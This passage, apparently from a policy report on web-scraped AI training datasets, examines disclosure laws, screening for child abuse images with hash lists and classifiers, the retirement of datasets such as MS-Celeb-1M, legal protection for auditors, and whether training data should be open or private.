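| Companies used MS-Celeb-1M for face recognition | No, because neither law covers ordinary face recognition systems |

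The summaries would be most useful for tracing which models were trained on a dataset. A summary from Midjourney, for example, would have had to name LAION-5B if the dataset was a large part of a model's public training data. Once the dataset's problems were known, outsiders could have identified the affected models without relying on companies' replies to journalists.

A summary would have been much less help in finding the problems. A developer using LAION-5B would name the dataset and perhaps link to it, and somebody like Thiel would still have to examine it. Descriptions of filtering don't add much either. Stability AI could truthfully have said it trained both Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 on filtered data, even though the filter for 2.1 was much looser.

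California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether their training data includes personal information, but it takes its definition from the state's privacy act, which excludes publicly available information. A developer with 168,000 public résumés in its training data could therefore argue that the data includes no personal information.

The best-documented image generator might not have needed a European summary at all. The Commission's guidelines treat an image generator as a general-purpose model if training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 reports 150,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, which can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second:

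$$150{,}000\times3{,}600\times3.12\times10^{14}\approx1.7\times10^{23}$$

Chips usually run at well under half their maximum speed during training, so the real figure was probably below the threshold. Newer generators generally take more computation and would be covered.

### Permission to test a model

Disclosure laws don't cover testing of the finished model, and UK criminal law stops people from testing whether a model can produce abuse images. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations that allow chosen AI developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to run these tests. The Act does not itself authorise anyone, so a test becomes lawful only when regulations cover both the tester and the kind of test.

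Unlike Gaussian probing, such a test could show whether a base model like Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce abuse images without an adaptor, but not whether the images in LAION-5B contributed to that ability. Permission to test models also does not clearly protect someone like Mark Russo, who was handling a dataset.

The Act also creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed or adapted to produce abuse images. The offence is aimed at specialised adaptors like those in Suriyakumar and colleagues' tests, rather than general-purpose generators that were trained on such images but not designed to produce them.

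## Rules for the data behind foundation models

A legally required summary can list a developer's datasets without revealing what is in them. Researchers and child protection organisations have proposed further rules for foundation models, the large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. Most of these proposals cover how a dataset's makers check it before release, maintain it afterwards and eventually take it down. The owners of the withdrawn datasets followed few of the proposed rules, so their cases give a rough idea of what each rule would have changed.

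### Screening before release

Dataset makers can screen a link-list dataset most easily while they are building it. LAION's software had to download each picture to get its CLIP score, and it could have computed a perceptual hash in the same pass. Comparing that hash with those of known abuse images takes little computing power. Thiel examined the dataset after LAION had discarded the pictures, so he needed PhotoDNA to fetch them again. He suggested to Hendrix that a child protection organisation could compute perceptual hashes of every image it holds, which would give dataset builders a more thorough check than exact matching.

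Builders first have to obtain a hash list. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, names the main suppliers. NCMEC has a team for online service providers, and the Internet Watch Foundation runs a matching service for eligible small businesses and startups. A research nonprofit like LAION fits neither description well, although it obtained hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre in 2024, after the scandal. In *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), ROOST, which makes free safety software, complains that documentation is scarce and the procedures for getting access to hash matching are opaque.

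Hash lists match only images that have already been catalogued. Classifiers can look for new ones, but ROOST describes them as often prohibitively expensive. Thorn advertises its classifier for screening both training data and users' uploads. In November 2026 OpenAI released another, developed with NCMEC's help and free to organisations it approves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the company's results for images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about the same number of abuse images. At fal, an early user, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images.

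Those results may not carry over to a web crawl, where abuse images are probably much rarer. If $\pi$ is the share of pictures that are abusive, $r$ the share of those that the classifier catches, and $f$ the share of harmless pictures that it wrongly flags, the proportion of correct flags is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose one picture in a million is abusive, which is close to the lower end of Thiel's guess for LAION-5B, and the classifier catches 85% of these but wrongly flags one harmless picture in a thousand. Across LAION-5B, the builder would find about 5,000 abuse images and get 5.85 million false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,200 would be correct.

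According to ROOST, OpenAI approves only organisations that can review flagged pictures and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's free program, Coop, handles both steps, so a small website can now meet this condition. The condition makes less sense for a dataset builder cleaning billions of pictures, who could delete every flagged picture without reviewing it and probably couldn't finish the review anyway.

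OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how it built and tested the classifier. ROOST calls it the first for a classifier of this kind. According to the card, the classifier performs worse on the youngest children, and nobody has yet tested it on video. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) points out a larger gap between racial groups. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If those rates held in a web crawl, a builder relying on the classifier would leave in about 387 of every 1,000 abuse images of Black children, compared with 97 to 155 of every 1,000 for the other groups.

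Rodriguez and colleagues caution that the test images may not be representative, but they expect other classifiers to have similar biases. Researchers quoted in Safe Online's *Evaluating AI Tools with Ethics, Fairness, and Purpose in Mind* had already found that existing tools often do worse for victims from underrepresented backgrounds. Other developers don't publish comparable figures, so buyers can't tell whether a rival product is better.

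Dataset builders need a different check for each problem they want to avoid. Screening for abuse images, for example, would not have caught the slurs in Tiny Images or the faces in MS-Celeb-1M. Some checks are easy, and three weeks spent reading the labels would have been enough to remove the slurs.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants dataset users to check for abuse images too, and university ethics boards to ask researchers where their training data come from. This might have stopped some projects that used NudeNet. But boards would first have to accept that reviewing web data is their job, and the board at Hong's university did not consider even a search through strangers' résumés to be research on human subjects.

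### Looking after a dataset after release

When MS-Celeb-1M disappeared, one of Microsoft's explanations was that the employee who ran the site had left. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* proposes that hosting sites link each dataset to a responsible contact and give it a new version number whenever a file changes. Both rules take little effort to follow. If Microsoft had named a successor, that person could have answered questions about the data and posted a notice.

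Version records are riskier for a dataset of image links, like LAION-5B, because a full log of changes would show people where to find the abuse images. Owners need to be able to announce that they removed illegal material without identifying the rows they removed.

*A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) recommends that users register before downloading a dataset, as ImageNet's must, because registration makes them easier to trace and hold accountable. Registration would have given Duke a list of people to contact after the withdrawal. The police requests for MegaFace suggest that it would not necessarily have kept anyone out, since a form restricts access only if somebody reads the answers and refuses some applicants.

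Hong and colleagues report that CommonPool and its related datasets had been downloaded 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Many of these downloads were probably repeats or automated. CommonPool's makers said the dataset was for academic research and that they did not condone its use for deployed models, but they released its list of image links under a licence that allows commercial use. Some people who asked for help on its software page said they were downloading it for a company.

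Owners also need to hear about problems and act on them quickly. The Canadian Centre wants anyone who distributes datasets or models to give users a way to report illegal content. Hugging Face already had one in August 2022, when a user reported an entry in LAION-5B and waited seven months for an answer. A deadline would have helped, but deleting a single row the day after a report would reveal which entry had been reported. The owner would have to suspend the whole file, or wait and remove the row along with many others.

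Datasets also need regular checks for dead links. A curator quoted in *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* wrote scripts to check periodically whether a dataset's items were still available, and the paper suggests keeping spare items to replace those that disappear. Scheduled checks would have let LAION remove the captions and addresses of deleted pictures, which it had told people would happen automatically.

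### A deprecation report for MS-Celeb-1M

Luccioni and colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal for retiring a dataset, which they call deprecation. Under their proposal, the dataset's owner would publish a six-part report.

The owner first gives the reasons for deprecating the dataset, including who is at risk and over what period. The second part is an execution and mitigation plan, which sets out how access will end, how the owner will announce it, and which derivative datasets the problem also affects. The third part lets users appeal, for example for more time, and names someone who will answer them. The fourth is a timeline. In the fifth, the owner explains who may still use a sealed copy, since auditors, courts and historians may need one. The last part is a publication check, in which conferences require authors to confirm that they have not used a deprecated dataset without permission.

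Luccioni and colleagues illustrate the report with FaceFeels, an invented collection of six million faces for training emotion detectors. The fictional laboratory behind it emails everyone who downloaded the data, allows 30 days for appeals and promises to decide each one within 15 days. It keeps a copy that only researchers working on fairness and audits may use.

Microsoft did almost none of this in 2019. The last column below fills in the report with facts that were public then or that researchers established within two years.

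| Part of the report | What Microsoft did | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Told a newspaper that the research challenge was over | Said that the dataset included private people who had not consented |
| Execution and mitigation | Took the site down, and the licence with it | Written to the competition's entrants and the authors of known papers, and named derivatives such as MS1M-ArcFace |
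| Appeals | Nothing | Let researchers ask for time to finish work in progress |
| Timeline | Gave no date or notice | Stopped downloads at once and set a date for deleting copies |
| Access afterwards | Announced nothing | Kept a sealed copy for auditors and for people asking whether they were in it |
| Publication check | Nothing | Asked conferences to reject new papers using the images |

Most of this would have taken a few people a few weeks. Harvey had already found more than 100 papers, and papers list their authors' email addresses. Microsoft, which has owned GitHub since 2018, was also well placed to contact the 21 GitHub projects that the Princeton team later found were offering models trained on the images.

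The FaceFeels laboratory leaves its data online for 30 days after announcing that they are harmful, which gives anyone a month to download them. Someone uploaded MS-Celeb-1M to Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft took it down, and a month's warning might have led to several such copies. Luccioni and colleagues allow for faster action where people are at risk, and a collection of faces gathered without consent should qualify.

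An owner's honest reason for withdrawing a dataset can be used against them in court. Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge this, and their framework lets owners be vague about legal reasons. Microsoft could therefore have given "the research challenge is over" as its reason and claimed to have complied. The framework is voluntary, though they point out that US regulators could generally enforce a company's public promise to follow it.

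They also want every dataset to have a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals give articles, because its page can still display the report after the data are gone. Research they cite found that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI. They propose that a leading conference or professional body keep a central list of deprecated datasets.

The history of MS-Celeb-1M suggests that a list of deprecated datasets would not achieve much on its own. Papers With Code, a catalogue of research papers and datasets, had marked it as deprecated, and Google's dataset search repeated the notice, but researchers still used the images hundreds of times. They would have a much better reason to stop if conferences rejected papers that used the dataset, but reviewers would have to recognise it. Someone using MS1M-ArcFace, which is derived from MS-Celeb-1M, might sincerely declare that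 they used no deprecated data, so the report should name derivatives.

If the owner has lost interest, somebody else may have to write the report. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025), which adapts the idea to the tests used to compare AI systems, would let government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations write it. It requires extra openness from them because their motives may differ from those of the tests' makers. Harvey could have written an accurate report on MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but only Microsoft could have supplied the sealed copy and, if it had one, a list of users.

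None of this reaches a company that keeps its copy private and publishes nothing, as Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge.

### Private warnings and protection for auditors

Thiel worked in computer security for about ten years before he audited LAION-5B. In that field, people who find a flaw customarily warn the owner privately, as LAION wanted. They usually set a deadline, after which they publish whether or not the owner has fixed the flaw. Luccioni and colleagues also draw on this practice, and suggest that owners should vary the timing and detail of a notice when the notice itself could cause harm.

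The disclosure method used for software needs changing for datasets. A software company can protect its users by sending them a repaired program, but a dataset's owner cannot repair the copies other people have downloaded. Taking a dataset offline is quick, though. LAION did it within a day, then needed eight months to repair the dataset. The deadline should therefore apply to the takedown, and could be a few days. Auditors who find illegal images would report them to a hotline first, as Thiel did.

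Auditors should publish their findings even if the dataset's owner cooperates. Otherwise, an owner who is warned privately could remove the dataset without telling its users why, as Microsoft did in response to the press.

Auditors need legal protection too, and the American bill on screening training data would mostly protect companies. Thiel told Hendrix that lawmakers had deliberate collectors in mind, so the law doesn't yet account for someone who stores a thousand abuse images among nearly six billion files. One solution would be to protect anyone who finds such images while examining a dataset, provided they report them promptly, delete what the hotline tells them to and don't continue searching by eye. Offenders would try to use this as an excuse, so letting auditors register beforehand would be safer.

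Mark Russo would not have registered, because he thought NudeNet contained only adults. He needed Google's reviewers to recognise a research dataset when he appealed. A rule could require companies to reconsider a suspension once a hotline confirms where the files came from. Wider access to services like PhotoDNA would also protect auditors, who could check a dataset distributed as a list of links before downloading anything.

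### Connecting a model to its data

The withdrawal of a dataset can affect a model only if somebody knows what the model was trained on. The dataset's name is not enough, because developers select parts of it and image links stop working. A useful record would give the dataset's identifier and version, the filters the developer applied, the download date and the name of any earlier model the new one started from. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, started from version 1.2 and inherited what that model had learned.

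The record could also include a hash of every picture used. At 32 bytes each, hashes for the 2.32 billion English entries in LAION-5B would take up

$$2.32\times10^{9}\times32\text{ bytes}\approx74\text{ gigabytes}$$

A list of hashes of every training image would fit on an ordinary laptop. A developer that had kept one could have compared it with the child protection organisations' lists in December 2023 and found out whether it had trained on known abuse images, even after the links had died. Stability AI replied that it had used a filtered part of the dataset, but nobody outside the company could check this. Developers should also store perceptual hashes, which can match resized copies.

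Keeping records of training data doesn't ensure that anyone will act on them. The model card for Stable Diffusion 1.5 listed the LAION data and the earlier model, which is more than most developers now reveal, yet the model stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after LAION withdrew its list. A rule would also have to require action when records link a model to withdrawn data, with a public notice at least and retraining or removal in serious cases.

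### Open data and LAION's new datasets

There is also a dispute about whether anyone should publish such datasets at all. LAION argues that openness is itself a safeguard, and says it releases its work "so anyone can inspect, reproduce, and build on them". The audits are the best evidence for this, because the auditors of LAION-5B and CommonPool did not need a company's permission, and outsiders could check LAION's repair in the same way. Thiel partly agrees. He told Hendrix that policy should push towards more transparency about what goes into models, although some of his colleagues thought that open models should not exist.

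Auditors tend to inspect datasets only after their release. Tiny Images was available for twelve years before anyone published an audit of its labels, and NudeNet for six before the Canadian Centre examined it. By then other people had copies. It is also illegal for most people to search a dataset for abuse images, the worst material it might contain. Openness would be a stronger safeguard if dataset makers gave auditors access before everyone else.

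LAION has moved on to video with LAION-BVD, a dataset of 1.3 billion video URLs from Common Crawl, released in 2026. According to LAION, it downloaded about 80 million of the videos, totaling 13.5 million hours, and automatically captioned 55 million clips and 300 million still frames. The dataset also includes captioned audio, and LAION has since announced LAION-Audio-XL, a separate web-scale collection of sound and text.

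The main safeguard LAION describes for LAION-BVD is a set of conditions for users. They may use the dataset only for research, which is stricter than the licence for Re-LAION. LAION also asks them to respect copyright and follow the law and the video platforms' terms. It warns that models may pick up biases from the data, and it has published a privacy policy. In its announcement, LAION mentions "lightweight filtering" when describing how it extracted clips, but it does not mention checking the data against lists of known abuse material, as it had urged other dataset builders to do in 2024. It may have done so without mentioning it.

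The risk of abuse images is probably lower than it was in LAION-5B, because YouTube supplied 97.1% of the videos and has its own technology for recognising known abuse videos. Consent is still a concern. "People & Blogs" is one of the largest categories, and the children's pictures that Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B included a still from an unlisted YouTube video. LAION's *Dataset Versions* describes some versions as containing addresses but no media files, which suggests that others do contain media. If so, deleting a family video from YouTube will not remove it from those versions.

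### The case against scraping

Hong and colleagues examined an open dataset and concluded that people should stop building AI on indiscriminately scraped data. Filters remove only what their makers thought to look for, and even then they miss a great deal, including the hundred million face images left unblurred in CommonPool. Even with perfect filters, the dataset would still consist of pictures and résumés that people had put online for other reasons. Filtering can make a photograph less dangerous to the person in it, but neither filtering nor an opt-out amounts to that person's consent.

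They also argue that, because one dataset can feed thousands of models, it is more practical to regulate the dataset (the "root") than to chase each model (the "leaves"). They prefer to do this by changing how the law treats "publicly available" information, so that a picture's presence on the open web no longer makes it free for any use. Birhane and Prabhu's proposal to use paid, consenting subjects was similar in spirit.

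The most serious objection is that such a rule would favour the largest companies. Facebook and Google can write permission to use their users' pictures into their terms of service, while a university laboratory or a nonprofit has no such option and would face the costs that Birhane and Prabhu worried about. If the rule counted a clause in the terms of service as consent, it would also not protect a wedding guest whose friend uploaded the picture.

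The objection is weaker for object recognition, since Asano and colleagues' results suggest that models for this task can often be trained without pictures of people. Developers of image generators have to choose between a smaller, more expensive dataset and one that includes people who never agreed to be in it. Nobody has yet shown how much worse a generator trained on the smaller dataset would be.

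### Closed data and what developers disclose

There is a reasonable argument for keeping training data private, although companies that do so tend to describe their screening instead of making that argument. A company that doesn't publish a list of links doesn't give strangers the addresses of abuse images or a child's passport. It can remove a picture without revealing where to find it, which LAION could do only by also deleting millions of harmless entries. It also controls the copies, so it can delete a picture completely. LAION's users lacked the protection of screening like Amazon's, which removed the suspected abuse images found in 2025 before the company trained its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026).

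Outsiders have to take all of this on trust. The audits described here were possible only because the data were public, so the lack of similar findings about private datasets is not evidence that they are cleaner. Images in a private dataset can also leak if a model memorises and reproduces them.

Amazon's case also shows how screening can protect a company's models without helping the people in the pictures. Amazon told Bloomberg, whose reporting The Star cites, that the data came from outside and that it lacked details of their origin that could help investigators. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it warned NCMEC in 2024 that its reports would not contain enough information to act on. Yet Amazon later supplied web addresses for the images it had confirmed, so at least some of the information evidently existed or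 was recoverable. If Amazon had recorded each picture's source from the start, NCMEC could have acted months earlier.

In 2026, the leading developers mostly disclose that they screen their training data, and sometimes that they found something. Google, Meta and Anthropic gave Bloomberg short answers of this kind. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) states in a brief passage on training, "We avoid and filter child sexual abuse material". In a letter to a US senator, OpenAI added that it removes sexually explicit material in general. Neither passage gives the number of pictures screened or removed, or estimates how many the filters missed.

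OpenAI's model card for its free classifier is far more informative. It reports how often the classifier fails, and for which children, even though this exposed the company to criticism. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that hiding such failures does not fix them, and the same is true of failures in screening training data. A developer could publish how many pictures it screened, how many matched and who checked the matches without releasing any of the pictures. Amazon eventually released much of this information, but only after its reports had misled the public.
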